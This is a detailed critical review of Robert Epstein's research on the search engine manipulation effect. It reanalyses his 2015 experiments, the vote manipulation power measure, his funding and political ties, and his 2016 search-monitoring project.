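# Criticism and replication of Robert Epstein's research on search engine manipulation

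## The 2015 experiments, their author and his funding

The psychologist Robert Epstein uses the term "search engine manipulation effect" (SEME) for the change in people's opinions or voting intentions when the order of search results favours one side. He maintains that this can shift the votes of undecided people by 20% or more, and that Google has moved millions of votes in American elections this way. In *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that Google alone had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. Epstein has a doctorate from Harvard and is a former editor-in-chief of *Psychology Today*. Since 2012 he has worked from the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology (AIBRT), a small non-profit he founded in Vista, California, where he is senior research psychologist.

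His claim raises three questions, and people on both sides of the dispute tend to answer one with evidence about another. The first is whether the order of search results can change opinions, which an experiment can test. The second is whether Google's results leaned towards one party, which requires a search audit, a study that collects real search results and measures their political lean. The third is whether those results changed anyone's vote, which is harder to establish because nobody can observe how the same voters would have behaved if they had seen different results. The five experiments that made SEME known, published in a single paper in 2015, directly address only the first question.

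### How the experiments worked

Epstein wrote the paper with Ronald Robertson, a colleague at AIBRT. They published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), and Epstein later reprinted it in his Senate testimony. The two built on earlier findings about lists. In an analysis of some 300 million clicks on one search engine, 91.5% were on the first page of results and almost a third were on the first result. In an experiment on ballots, the candidate listed first gained 15% in votes. Epstein and Robertson suspected that search rankings might affect voters in the same way, and could influence them more than a partisan newspaper or television channel. They argued that parties compete for attention in the press, but one company controls search in most countries, and a candidate disfavoured by its rankings would have no way to compensate.

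For each of the first three experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited 102 people in the San Diego area through advertisements and notices in senior recreation centres, and paid them $25 each. They chose Australia's 2010 election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because Americans would know almost nothing about it and so would be undecided.

Each participant first read brief biographies of the two candidates. They then rated both on 10-point scales for overall impression, trust and liking, marked on a scale from −5 to +5 how likely they were to vote for one or the other, and said which of the two they would vote for that day. Next, they spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real search results, six to a page over five pages. They could open any result, move between pages and stop whenever they felt ready. On average they spent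 between ten and eleven minutes. Then they answered the same questions again.

All participants had the same 30 web pages, and only the order varied. Three independent observers had rated how far each page favoured Gillard or Abbott. One randomly chosen group saw the most pro-Gillard pages at the top and the most pro-Abbott pages at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse. A third, the control group, saw a ranking that favoured neither candidate, which gave an idea of the effect of reading alone. Neither the participants nor the assistants supervising them knew the hypothesis or who was in which group.

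The basic design is sound. If the groups start out alike and later differ, the order of the results is the obvious explanation, apart from chance. But the design doesn't show why the order matters. Participants clicked more on high results and spent most of their time on the first page, much as people do on real search engines, so those in the Gillard group mostly read pages that favoured Gillard. A result's position may itself persuade people, or it may matter only because it affects what they read.

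After the second vote, the researchers asked whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" the participants, avoiding the word "biased" so as not to suggest it. They counted participants as aware of the manipulation only if they ticked the box and then wrote a comment that pointed to bias. Someone who saw the slant and did not mind it would have counted as unaware. In the second and third experiments, the researchers tried to disguise the slant by moving one strongly opposed result up to the first page, to fourth place in the second experiment and third place in the third.

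The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The researchers recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $1 each. The fifth experiment switched from Australia to a live campaign, India's 2014 parliamentary election. Its 2,150 participants were English-speaking voters who were undecided and had not yet cast a ballot. It used three rankings, one favouring each of Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi, and had no neutral control group. Partway through, the researchers hired an Indian consultant and adjusted the rankings on the consultant's advice.

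| Experiment | Participants | Election | Ranking | Share who noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102, San Diego | Australia 2010 | Undisguised | 25% |
| 2 | 102, San Diego | Australia 2010 | Opposed result in fourth place | 15% |
| 3 | 102, San Diego | Australia 2010 | Opposed result in third place | 0% |
| 4 | 2,100, online, US | Australia 2010 | Opposed result in third place | 8.6% |
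| 5 | 2,150, India | India 2014 | One of three candidates favoured | 0.5% |

The paper's main measure is vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase, from before to after the search, in participants choosing the candidate their rankings favoured. It was highest in the second San Diego experiment, at 63.3%, and lowest in India, at 10.6%, where people already knew the candidates well. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, that the shift can be much larger in some demographic groups, and that the bias can be hidden so well that people show no awareness of it. They added that a search company therefore had the power to influence a substantial number of elections "with impunity".

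### Epstein, Google and the Republicans

Epstein was at odds with Google before he ran these experiments. In 2012 the company began warning users that malware had compromised his website. According to The Outline's *Meet the man trying to catch Google search at its worst*, he could not find a virus and sent an angry email, with copies to Google's co-founder Larry Page, a Google attorney, his congressman and journalists at three national publications. The infection turned out to be real, though Epstein maintained that it posed little danger to visitors.

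By September of that year he was arguing for "hawkish regulation" of Google in *The Kernel*, a British publication, and a four-part series in the *Huffington Post*, "Why Google should be regulated", followed in the autumn. AIBRT's list of his writings includes both. He dates the discovery of SEME to 2013, so he had reached his view of the company before he had the evidence for which he is now known. A critic could conclude that he had a grievance against Google and looked for data to support it. The dates also fit another explanation, that an unwelcome encounter with Google led him to think about its power.

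In the 2015 paper, the authors declared no conflict of interest. Journals' conflict-of-interest rules are mainly about money, and there is no public sign that Epstein stood to gain financially from Google's troubles. But by then he was publicly campaigning for the regulation of Google, the company to which his conclusions most obviously applied, and disclosing this in the paper would have helped readers.

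Critics also point to the ethics approval, which came from AIBRT's own institutional review board, the committee that weighs a study's risks to its participants. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) again cite approval by AIBRT's board, which they describe as federally registered, in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*. In-house approval is not irregular, since universities also review their own researchers, but at an institute this small the reviewers are much less independent of the researchers. The approval mattered most in India, where the researchers were trying to change the minds of real voters during an election. They defended this by arguing that the sample was tiny compared with the electorate and that the design as a whole favoured no candidate. The criticism of the approval does not affect whether the measurements are right, because a review board protects participants and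 does not verify findings.

The charge of partisanship rests on where Epstein publishes and who invites him. In September 2016 he wrote about Google's autocomplete for Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Business Insider noted that RT and Sputnik also quoted him that year in articles alleging that Google was hiding information about Clinton's health. AIBRT lists six articles by him in the *Daily Caller* and five in the *Epoch Times*, both conservative outlets, between 2016 and 2022, as well as a talk to a Tea Party group in Ohio. His earlier pieces had mostly appeared in outlets such as *TIME*, *Politico*, *Quartz* and the left-wing magazine *Dissent*. He did not move entirely to conservative outlets, since *USA Today* and *Bloomberg Businessweek* published him in 2019.

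Republican politicians took an interest in Epstein at about the same time and cited his work at a House hearing on Google in December 2018. At that hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Jerry Nadler, dismissed political bias in search engines as a "fantasy dreamed up by some conservatives". Epstein testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2019, where he had a long exchange with Senator Ted Cruz. Within weeks, President Trump tweeted a version of Epstein's vote estimate. NewsBusters' *Dr. Epstein and MRC’s Schneider EXPOSE Google the ‘Fount of All Evil’* (2023) reports that Epstein spoke at a seminar on election integrity that the attorney Cleta Mitchell had organised for conservative leaders.

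Epstein replies that his findings run against his own politics. He told senators in 2019 that he had been a "vocal public supporter" of Clinton, and in 2023 that he leans left. Power Line's *Psychologist* (2019), a post on a conservative blog, repeated the phrase about Clinton. "I have become a darling of conservatives, which is driving me crazy," he said in a 2019 profile in the Los Angeles Times, *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left*. He complained that people closer to him politically did not want to hear what he had to say. This is a fair answer to anyone who supposes that he set out to help Republicans, but a weaker one to the suspicion that he holds a grudge against Google, or that an appreciative audience has affected how far he takes his claims.

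Epstein's claims have grown. In his interview with The Outline, when his network to monitor search results was still only a plan, he said he did not believe that Silicon Valley executives were actively altering results to influence elections. He was more worried about negligence than malice. In 2023 he told the Senate that Google's leaders had resolved after Trump's victory to prevent another, and had "made good on this promise in 2020". Experiments with a mock search engine cannot support that allegation, because it concerns the intent of Google's leaders.

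### Who pays for AIBRT

Most of the institute's donors are not publicly known. ProPublica's *American Institute For Behavioral Research And Technology*, a summary of the institute's tax filings, lists yearly revenue from 2012 to 2024, nearly all of it from contributions, but does not name the donors. American law does not require a public charity to publish their names.

AIBRT took in only $185,000 in 2013 and $237,912 in 2014, when Epstein was running the experiments he published in 2015. He needed little money for them, because participants in the four American experiments received $25 each in San Diego and $1 online, less than $10,000 in total. The larger sums came later, with the monitoring of real search results. Revenue was $64,433 in 2019, $1.1 million in 2020, $132,723 in 2021 and $3.0 million in 2022. About 85% of the roughly $8.4 million that AIBRT took in from 2016 to 2024 arrived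 in years with a federal election.

A few payments to AIBRT can be traced because private foundations have to list the grants they make. Granted AI's *American Institute For Behavioral Research And Technology*, which draws on those lists, shows $138,000 from the William H. Donner Foundation in 2023 and about $2,000 from the Fletcher Beacon Foundation. Together these grants make up less than 2% of AIBRT's revenue since 2012. Epstein's papers and press interviews add little. Epstein and colleagues name AIBRT as the sponsoring institution of their 2025 experiment, but its money comes from the same anonymous donors. The Outline reports that Epstein alluded to cash payments in the founding of his monitoring network without explaining them.

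AIBRT tells prospective donors that it refuses restricted gifts to avoid being "unduly influenced by funding sources". The Donner grant is slightly at odds with this policy, because the foundation recorded on a tax form that the grant was for building a nationwide "Digital Shield", Epstein's name for the monitoring network. However, a purpose recorded this way does not necessarily bind the recipient, and there is no evidence that any donor has shaped a result.

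The institute's dependence on alarm to raise money seems a more serious problem than any single gift. AIBRT asks for donations under titles such as *End Big Tech Manipulations*, and its donation page puts the request beside Epstein's claims about shifted votes. If he found that Google's rankings were harmless, the appeal would lose its basis. His personal income is hardly a factor, since ProPublica lists less than $10,000 in pay and benefits for him in each year from 2020 to 2024.

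### Peer review and Google's denials

Epstein has published his experiments in peer-reviewed journals, which counts in their favour. PNAS accepted the 2015 paper with Jacob Shapiro, a politics professor at Princeton, as guest editor, and later experiments have appeared in *PLOS ONE* and *Computers in Human Behavior*. But Epstein issued his finding that Google favoured Clinton in 2016 as an AIBRT white paper, without peer review. Shapiro seems to have regarded the effect on real elections as an open question. Four years after the PNAS paper came out, he told the Los Angeles Times that scholars still had to work out how to "nail down how consequential this is".

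Google is Epstein's most vocal critic. It has called his findings on the 2016 election "nothing more than a poorly constructed conspiracy theory", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the House hearing in 2018 that the company had looked into his work and found the methodology flawed. In 2019 Google went further and told Business Insider that the 2015 study had been "debunked", but the statement it supplied denied that it had ever "re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment". Even if true, this denial doesn't rebut the experiments, because Google could have the power to manipulate political sentiment without ever using it. Google also has an interest in the dispute, since a legislator who believed Epstein would have good reason to regulate its main product.

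Epstein's political allies, his anonymous donors and his history with Google are reasons to check his work more closely, but they don't determine whether it is right. Outsiders can check at least the 2015 experiments, because Epstein and Robertson released the full data with the paper.

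## Who was tested and how the shift was calculated

The tables in the 2015 paper list how many people chose each candidate before and after searching, which is enough to recalculate its main results. In the online American experiment, Epstein and Robertson showed 700 people rankings that favoured Gillard and 700 other people rankings that favoured Abbott. Before the search, 317 people in the Gillard group chose Gillard and 384 in the Abbott group chose Abbott, so 701 people already supported the candidate their rankings would favour. Afterwards, the figures were 489 and 472, a total of 961. Vote manipulation power (VMP) is the increase divided by the starting number, which here is 260/701, or 37.1%.

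Those 260 extra supporters are 18.6% of the 1,400 people in the two groups, and the favoured candidate's share rose by 18.6 percentage points, from 50.1% to 68.6%. The 37% and 18.6% figures are both correct, but saying that the rankings shifted "37% of voters" suggests twice as many people as the net number who moved.

The gap between the VMP and the percentage-point shift is wider in India. The number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose from 728 to 805 out of 2,150, which gives a VMP of 10.6% but a shift of 3.6 percentage points.

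| Experiment | Supporters of favoured candidate | People in biased groups | VMP | Percentage-point shift | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, San Diego | 31 to 46 | 68 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 8.8 points to Abbott |
| 2, San Diego | 30 to 49 | 68 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 23.5 points to Gillard |
| 3, San Diego | 30 to 41 | 68 | 36.7% | 16.2 | None |
| 4, online, US | 701 to 961 | 1,400 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 6.3 points to Gillard |
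| 5, India | 728 to 805 | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | No control group |

VMP also depends heavily on how popular a candidate is at the start. In India, Gandhi and Modi gained similar numbers of supporters in the groups whose rankings favoured them, 29 and 32 respectively. But Gandhi started with 115 supporters and Modi with 430, so if VMP were calculated separately for each, Gandhi's would be 25.2% and Modi's 7.4%. Epstein and Robertson chose the measure because they believed it was what someone trying to rig an election would most want to know, but such a person would surely care more about the number of votes.

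### What the control groups add

The 2015 results do not fit well with Epstein's 2023 testimony to senators that the preferences of control groups typically shift "very little or not at all". In the online experiment, the number of people in the control group who chose Gillard rose from 333 to 377 out of 700, although the search ranking they saw favoured neither candidate. In the second San Diego experiment, the number rose from 14 to 22 out of 34. A change of eight people in such a small group could be largely chance, but the online result suggests that simply reading about the two candidates helped Gillard.

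This drift has little effect on the combined figure because it inflates the shift in the Gillard group and reduces the shift in the Abbott group. Online, Gillard gained 24.6 points in her group and Abbott gained 12.6 in his. Measured against the control group, the gains were 18.3 and 18.9 points. The average of 18.6 is therefore a fair estimate of the effect of a one-sided ranking, compared with a neutral one, in this experiment.

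The India experiment had no control group, but the combined shift of 3.6 points is still evidence that the order of results mattered. If events that week had pushed everyone towards Modi, his support would have risen in the group shown results favouring him, but support for Gandhi and Kejriwal would have fallen in theirs. With groups of similar size, these changes would roughly cancel out. The experiment cannot show how much each ranking helped its candidate compared with a neutral one. The raw gains were 4.1 points for Gandhi, 2.3 for Kejriwal and 4.2 for Modi.

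### Zweig's critique of the measure

In *Watching the watchers*, a 2017 working paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the German computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that VMP greatly exaggerates the effect. She mainly objects that it adds together the results of opposite manipulations, although a real search company would favour only one candidate. She also objects to the original study's description of VMP as "the proportion of those undecided voters who can be swayed by SEME".

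To show how odd the measure is, Zweig invents an experiment with three candidates and three groups of 600 people. Each candidate starts with 200 supporters in every group and rises to 420 in the group whose rankings favour them. Across the three groups, the favoured candidates gain 660 supporters on a starting total of 600, so VMP is 110%.

That last point is correct, but it is an argument against the paper's description of the figure, not against the calculation. A percentage increase exceeds 100% whenever something more than doubles, as each candidate's support does in her example. The paper's own data contain a more extreme case from the first San Diego experiment, where Gillard went from 8 supporters to 22 in the group that favoured her, an increase of 175%. Such a figure is absurd only as a share of voters, which is how the paper describes it.

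The objection to adding opposite manipulations needs some algebra. Let *s* be the favoured candidate's share of undecided voters before the search, and *V* the VMP, written as a fraction. Then:

- the candidate's share rises from *s* to *s*(1 + *V*), a gain of *sV*;
- in a two-way race the rival loses the same amount, so the margin between them changes by 2*sV*;
- if the race starts level, *s* = ½, so the gain is *V*/2 and the change in the margin is *V*.

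If 100 undecided voters are split 50–50, a VMP of 20% means the favoured candidate rises to 60 votes and the rival falls to 40. Only ten people have switched, but the margin is now 20 votes. In a two-way race that starts level, VMP is therefore the change in the winning margin among undecided voters.

Combining the two groups also makes *s* close to one half. It includes Gillard's supporters in one group and Abbott's in the other, and if the groups start out alike, those two shares add up to about 100%. The doubling that Zweig objects to is therefore the same doubling that converts votes gained into a change in the margin, and it does not require a company to favour both candidates at once.

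This rescues the formula that Epstein and Robertson use to estimate *W*, the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn:

*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP

Here *i* is the proportion of voters with internet access and *u* is the proportion of them who are undecided. The formula can hold for a two-way race if undecided voters start evenly split and the VMP from the experiment applies to them. But the paper's wording is wrong by a factor of two. The net share of people swayed in the online experiment was 18.6%, so multiplying the number of undecided voters by 37.1% would give twice the correct number of votes gained.

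The formula fails with three candidates. If the favoured candidate takes votes equally from two rivals, each rival loses *sV*/2, and the margin over each changes by 1.5*sV*. In an even three-way race *s* is one third, so the margin changes by 0.5*V*. Epstein and Robertson get 0.75*V* because they assume an even three-way split but keep the two-way value of one half for *s*, so the vote totals in their derivation add up to one and a half times the electorate. They conclude that *W* in a three-way race is between 75% and 100% of its two-way value, but the even split they treat as the lowest case gives 50%. For India, a VMP of 10.6% would change the margin over each rival by about 5 points if both lose equally, rather than the 8 points their formula would give.

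Zweig proposes two measures to replace VMP for India. Depending on the candidate, she puts the shift at 2% to 4% of all participants, or 3% to 10% of those who had first chosen someone else. The first measure, which is the easiest to understand, is simply the percentage-point shift. She also worries that VMP counts people who waver between all three candidates more than once. This did not happen in the data, because no participant was in more than one group, but her concern is a good reason not to add up the three results as if they described separate sets of persuadable voters.

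Other researchers have repeated Zweig's criticism without adding to it. Bonart and Schaer (2018), in *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results*, mention complaints of exaggerated effect sizes, and Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, note doubts about the strength of SEME. Both papers cite only Zweig for these criticisms.

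Epstein and his colleagues have said little in reply. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) mention that "one author" had called VMP a poor measure in an article that wasn't peer reviewed, a description that fits Zweig. They respond that the experiments may have underestimated the effect, since people in real life could see biased results many times. That may be true, but it doesn't address the arithmetic. They justify combining the two biased groups by saying that they assigned participants at random.

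Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) repeat the confusing description in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, where they call a VMP of 44.1% a "shift in the proportion of people" voting for the favoured candidate. From an even split, that proportion would have risen by only about 22 percentage points. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, correctly describe the measure as a percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favoured side.

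### Where the 20% comes from

All four American experiments exceeded the paper's headline figure of 20% when the shift is measured by VMP, but two did when it is measured in percentage points. The experiment in India, the only one with voters in a live campaign, fell below 20% on both measures, but Zweig traces the headline figure to a second calculation that Epstein and Robertson made with the Indian data.

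In that calculation they removed 56 people who had chosen the favoured candidate before the search and someone else afterwards. This reduced the starting number of supporters from 728 to 672 and left the final number at 805, so the increase was 133 instead of 77, or 19.8% of 672. They did the same for the 891 people who took part after an Indian consultant had helped to improve the rankings. Removing 28 people from that group raised its VMP from 12.3% to 24.5%.

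Excluding people because of how they responded to an experiment is a serious mistake if the aim is to measure an average effect. Some people change their minds whatever they read, and a before-and-after comparison works because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 200 people are evenly divided between two candidates, the rankings have no effect, and ten people on each side switch at random. The true VMP is zero. Removing the ten who left the favoured candidate makes support appear to rise from 90 to 100, an increase of 11%. With this method, any switching towards the favoured candidate produces a positive result.

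Epstein and Robertson excluded the 56 because they thought these participants might have reacted against the bias, and that a search company with detailed profiles of its users would avoid showing biased rankings to such people. A company might well be able to do this, but it would have to identify them in advance, whereas Epstein and Robertson identified them from their final answers. The experiment does not show that a profile could have predicted who they were, or that they were reacting against the rankings rather than changing their minds for ordinary reasons.

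A fairer test of targeting would use one set of participants to find the traits that predict a backlash, then exclude people with those traits from the manipulation in a second set. The experiment measured a shift of 10.6%, and without such a test, the 19.8% figure is a guess about what a very skilful manipulator might achieve.

The 56 exclusions also make it possible to count how many people moved each way, with 133 moving towards the favoured candidate and 56 away. From these counts, a standard calculation for paired answers puts the shift in India between about 2.3 and 4.8 percentage points, or a VMP of roughly 7% to 14%. The published interval is narrower, at 8.3% to 12.8%. Its width matches a formula for a simple proportion of the original supporters, but VMP is not such a proportion. The effect in India is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because even the wider interval excludes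 zero.

### Where the 80% comes from

Epstein often adds that the shift can reach 80% in some demographic groups. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (Epstein and Flores, 2024) repeats the figure in its opening summary. The figure is the VMP for people in the online American experiment who described themselves as moderate Republicans, with a 95% interval of 62.5% to 97.5%. Zweig mistakenly says that it comes from India.

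The paper does not give the number of supporters behind the 80%, but the width of the interval implies about 20 before the search and 36 afterwards, a net gain of about 16 people. The 80% is the increase in the number of supporters, not the share of voters who changed sides.

Zweig's mistake about the country does not weaken her statistical objection. Epstein and Robertson combined participants' traits, including age, sex, income, state, party and ideology, into groups such as female conservatives aged 30 and over. They then listed the ten groups that seemed most vulnerable and the ten that seemed least. When researchers examine many small groups, some will show large effects by luck, and luck probably contributed to the effect in the top group. The usual 95% interval does not account for the search through many groups. Zweig compares this to throwing a fair die until it produces eight sixes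 in ten throws.

Epstein and Robertson called the groups "somewhat arbitrary, overlapping, and by no means definitive". On the list for India, the figures range from 72.7% for unemployed men from Kerala to −11.8% for conservative women. The negative figure may reflect a real backlash, but chance would also produce one somewhere on a long list when the average effect is small.

Some groups may still be more susceptible than others. In the online experiment, Republicans as a whole had a VMP of 54.4%, compared with 37.7% for Democrats, and these larger groups are a better guide than moderate Republicans alone. To establish a real difference, though, researchers would have to choose the group beforehand and test it on new participants.

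### Who took part

The last two experiments had large enough samples to show that an effect existed. The effect may be a different size among voters in general, because the participants were paid volunteers who differed from the electorate in several ways.

In San Diego, 61% of participants did not have a job, compared with 40% of the American voting population, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about two to one. The online sample was younger and more liberal. Half called themselves liberal and a fifth conservative, and fewer than 2% were 65 or older, compared with about 18% of the voting population. 86% of online participants said they had used a search engine to look up political candidates before, compared with 52% in San Diego.

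Epstein and Robertson weighted the online results to match the population by age, sex, race and education, which lowered VMP only slightly, from 37.1% to between 33.5% and 36.7%, depending on the method. Weighting cannot make 38 older people representative of all older voters, and these weights did not account for politics. But the sample's liberal lean did not necessarily inflate the result, since Republicans in the sample shifted more than Democrats.

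The sample in India was less representative of the electorate. Everyone spoke English, 90% had a university degree and 71% were men. Fewer than 7% were 45 or older, compared with a third of literate adults in the census. Weighting by age, sex and location reduced VMP from 10.6% to about 9.5%, but the experiment provides little evidence about the hundreds of millions of Indian voters who do not speak English.

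Depending on the experiment, Epstein also uses "undecided" to mean either people who have not made up their minds or people who know nothing about the election. Americans asked about Gillard and Abbott were undecided in the second sense. They rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 out of 10 in San Diego and 1.9 online, and most had probably never thought about the choice before. This had the advantage that prior loyalties could hardly interfere, but someone with no stake in an election who is forced to pick a side after reading two short biographies may abandon that choice much more easily than a real voter would.

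The participants in India said they were undecided, but they rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10, and 58% chose Modi before the search. Zweig doubts that they were undecided. Many probably had a preference but weren't fully committed to it, like many undecided voters in real elections.

VMP seems to depend heavily on how well people know the candidates. In the online experiment, it was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. The second figure is uncertain, with an interval of 9.1% to 29.5%, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant. In India the figures were 13.7% and 10.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Epstein and colleagues also accept that VMP tends to be lower when people know the candidates. The India experiment is therefore a better guide than the experiments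 about Australia to a national election, in which most voters have heard of the main candidates for months. However, it also differed from those experiments in its voters, web pages and number of candidates.

Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that their small samples from one city "might even have exaggerated the effect size" in the first three experiments. Small studies often exaggerate effects because they tend to attract notice when chance makes their results large. Their larger experiment is somewhat reassuring, because it repeated the third San Diego experiment with about 20 times as many people and produced an almost identical VMP.

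### What the participants' answers can show

Participants answered the same questions twice within minutes, so they could have guessed that the researchers were looking for a change. Those who had just read several pages praising Gillard would also have known which change to expect. A control group cannot remove this problem, because its members read a more balanced selection and had no such cue. Repeating the questions could also have reduced the measured shift, if people stuck to their first answer to seem consistent.

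In the online experiment, VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and 36.3% among those who did not, which is compatible with the guessing explanation. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search engines so much that a visible slant seems to confirm that the favoured candidate is better. People who noticed the slant may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or read more of the slanted pages. The two intervals overlap, so the groups may not differ at all. Most of those who shifted had not noticed the bias, so compliance with an obvious slant is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

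Nobody checked whether the new preferences lasted. Epstein and Robertson said they could not rule out "only a transient effect", and noted that attitude changes in the laboratory sometimes last just hours. They speculated that repeated exposure during a campaign would stabilise and strengthen the change. But a campaign also exposes people to advertisements, news and conversations that favour the other side, none of which reached participants between the search and the second vote.

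## From laboratory shifts to millions of votes

A shift in voting preferences in the laboratory carries over to an election only if four things are true. Google's real rankings have to lean towards one candidate. Undecided voters have to look up the candidates and read those results. News, advertising and conversations elsewhere must not cancel the effect, and the effect has to last until people vote. Epstein has gathered evidence on the first point, starting with a monitoring project in 2016, but he assumes the other three in his national vote estimates.

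Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?*, a short commentary on Epstein's research in India, raises two doubts about the voters. Not everyone uses a search engine to learn about candidates, and Epstein and his colleagues assumed an equally strong effect on every undecided voter. The first doubt identifies a real gap in Epstein and Robertson's formula for the largest margin a search engine could overturn, which assumes that everyone with internet access will see the rankings. Nearly half of their San Diego participants had never used a search engine to look up a political candidate. The second doubt is less damaging, because a vote total requires only the average effect. Differences between voters don't matter if the participants are representative, but paid volunteers choosing between two unfamiliar Australian candidates probably weren't.

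Epstein argues that competing information cannot offset the influence of search results. In 2019 Senate testimony quoted by The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, he said that advertisements and news stories are "competitive and visible, like billboards", whereas nobody can counteract what a search company does. A campaign cannot buy a higher place in Google's unpaid results, but it can reach the same voter in other ways. For example, someone who reads a page of pro-Clinton results in the morning may watch a Trump rally that evening.

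Epstein argues that small shifts add up over time. In an article on the Gatestone Institute's website, he describes them growing over six months until the number of votes shifted to Democrats exceeds the number shifted to Republicans by more than 100,000. His argument requires the early shifts to last until election day, but his 2015 experiments followed people for minutes.

### The 2016 monitoring project

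Epstein recruited 95 people in 24 states, 21 of whom said they were undecided. Between May and November 2016 he automatically collected the first page of results from 13,207 election-related searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and the 98,044 web pages those results linked to. He published the findings in 2017 as a white paper with Robertson and two AIBRT colleagues. An early version, which TheBlaze summarised that year, covered 4,045 searches on Google and Yahoo in the last 25 days of the campaign.

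Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how strongly each web page favoured Clinton or Trump. Epstein averaged their ratings and checked where each web page had appeared in the search results. He found that Google's results favoured Clinton in all ten positions on the first page of results, and put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in 1,000.

Ryan Singel, of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, objected that the researchers had never defined a biased result. He told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that they had simply "asked random people" (Kruzel, 2019, *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*). Epstein's account of the ratings to The Daily Signal partly answers this, since averaging the judgments of several raters is a normal way to measure slant, but it does not settle what a score means. The *Access Hollywood* recording of Trump came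 out a week before the 25-day period, and raters would probably have scored an accurate report about it as favouring Clinton. Such a page might well influence a voter, but finding it near the top of the results would not show that Google had ranked it unfairly.

Epstein has also given two accounts of how Google compared with other search engines. In the early version, he and his colleagues reported that Yahoo favoured Clinton too, though less than half as strongly as Google. In 2019 he tweeted that the bias was "absent on Bing & Yahoo". Yahoo's lean may have been too small to be statistically significant in the full sample, but that would not mean there was no bias.

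The project's worst flaw is its treatment of Gmail users, whose searches Epstein and his colleagues discarded, partly because some looked automated and partly because the results were much less biased. They suggested that Google might have identified the recruits through Gmail and sent them unbiased results. Singel called this "equally laughable and sad". Justin Levitt, an election-law professor at Loyola Law School, told Business Insider that it was "a weird methodological choice" to drop results after the fact because they did not fit.

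Epstein's suspicion is not impossible, but he would have needed to test it, for example by giving some recruits new accounts that Google could not connect with him. Removing the less biased searches was bound to raise the average bias. A huge number of Google users have Gmail accounts, so the discarded results may have been closer to what most voters saw. He could have reported the figures with and without those results, but the white paper does not even disclose how many people he removed.

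Hillary Clinton criticized the sample size in a 2019 tweet, saying the study "was based on 21 undecided voters". Epstein replied that this "makes no sense", and he was right, because the recruits supplied search results and he did not measure their votes. He took the size of the effect from the 2015 experiments, which had more than 4,500 participants.

The sample is still a weakness because Epstein's 13,207 searches came from at most 95 people, or about 139 each. He says that more recruits would have improved the finding "only marginally", but searches by the same person are not independent, and a significance test that treats them as independent will exaggerate the certainty of the result. Results also seem to have varied between people. According to The Washington Times (2017), men and residents of Democratic-leaning states saw more than twice as many pro-Clinton articles as women and residents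 of Republican-leaning ones.

When critics pointed out that the white paper had not been through peer review, Epstein told The Daily Signal that reviewers for two scientific conferences had examined his method. He added that peer review was "somewhat irrelevant", because he was developing a monitoring system, not running an experiment. His argument would be reasonable if he had only built an archive, but he also used it to draw conclusions about a presidential election.

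### Separating Google from the news

Levitt pointed out that mainstream news outlets tend to lean left, so if Google's results did favour Clinton, they may simply have reflected the news. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet that welcomed Epstein's findings, also thought the media were the more probable cause.

In tweets that Barrett collected for the Daily Wire, Epstein replied that the cause of the bias makes no difference, because it shifted votes whether or not anyone at Google had intended it. This addresses Google's intentions but not Levitt's point. If the news as a whole favoured Clinton, voters who never used Google would have read much the same coverage, and Google would have added little.

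Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, offer a way to separate the two. They give each item a score for its political lean and then calculate three quantities:

- input bias, the average score of all the items relevant to a search;
- output bias, which takes the average of the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, and then averages those averages, so that high results count most;
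- ranking bias, which is output bias minus input bias.

If four pages score 1, 1, 0 and −1, where positive numbers favour Clinton, the input bias is 0.25 whatever their order. With the pro-Clinton pages first, the output bias is 0.73, so the ranking adds 0.48. Reversing the order gives an output bias of −0.31 and a ranking bias of −0.56. If all four pages had the same score, no order could add any bias.

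Kulshrestha and colleagues applied this to 25 political searches on Twitter in December 2015, during a week with two presidential debates. The available tweets leaned Democratic on average, but Twitter's ranking changed that lean and sometimes reversed it. In searches for each party's most popular candidate, the available tweets leaned towards the other party. The ranking reduced that lean for the Democrat and increased it for the Republican. So a ranking system can add political bias, and critics cannot just assume that Google's results mirrored the news.

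Epstein's 2016 data cannot show whether Google caused the pro-Clinton lean in all ten positions, because he kept only the first page of results. The lean could have arisen because most of the relevant pages favoured Clinton, or because Google had pushed pro-Trump pages onto the second page.

Robertson, Epstein's co-author on both the 2015 paper and the white paper, later studied the question with other colleagues in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018). They collected search results from the computers of 187 people after Trump's inauguration and scored each website by the party of the registered voters who shared it on Twitter. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ordering moved the average lean to the right. Epstein's theory that Google's ranking favours Democrats would predict the opposite, although the data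 come from a different period and measure a site's audience rather than whether a page favours a candidate.

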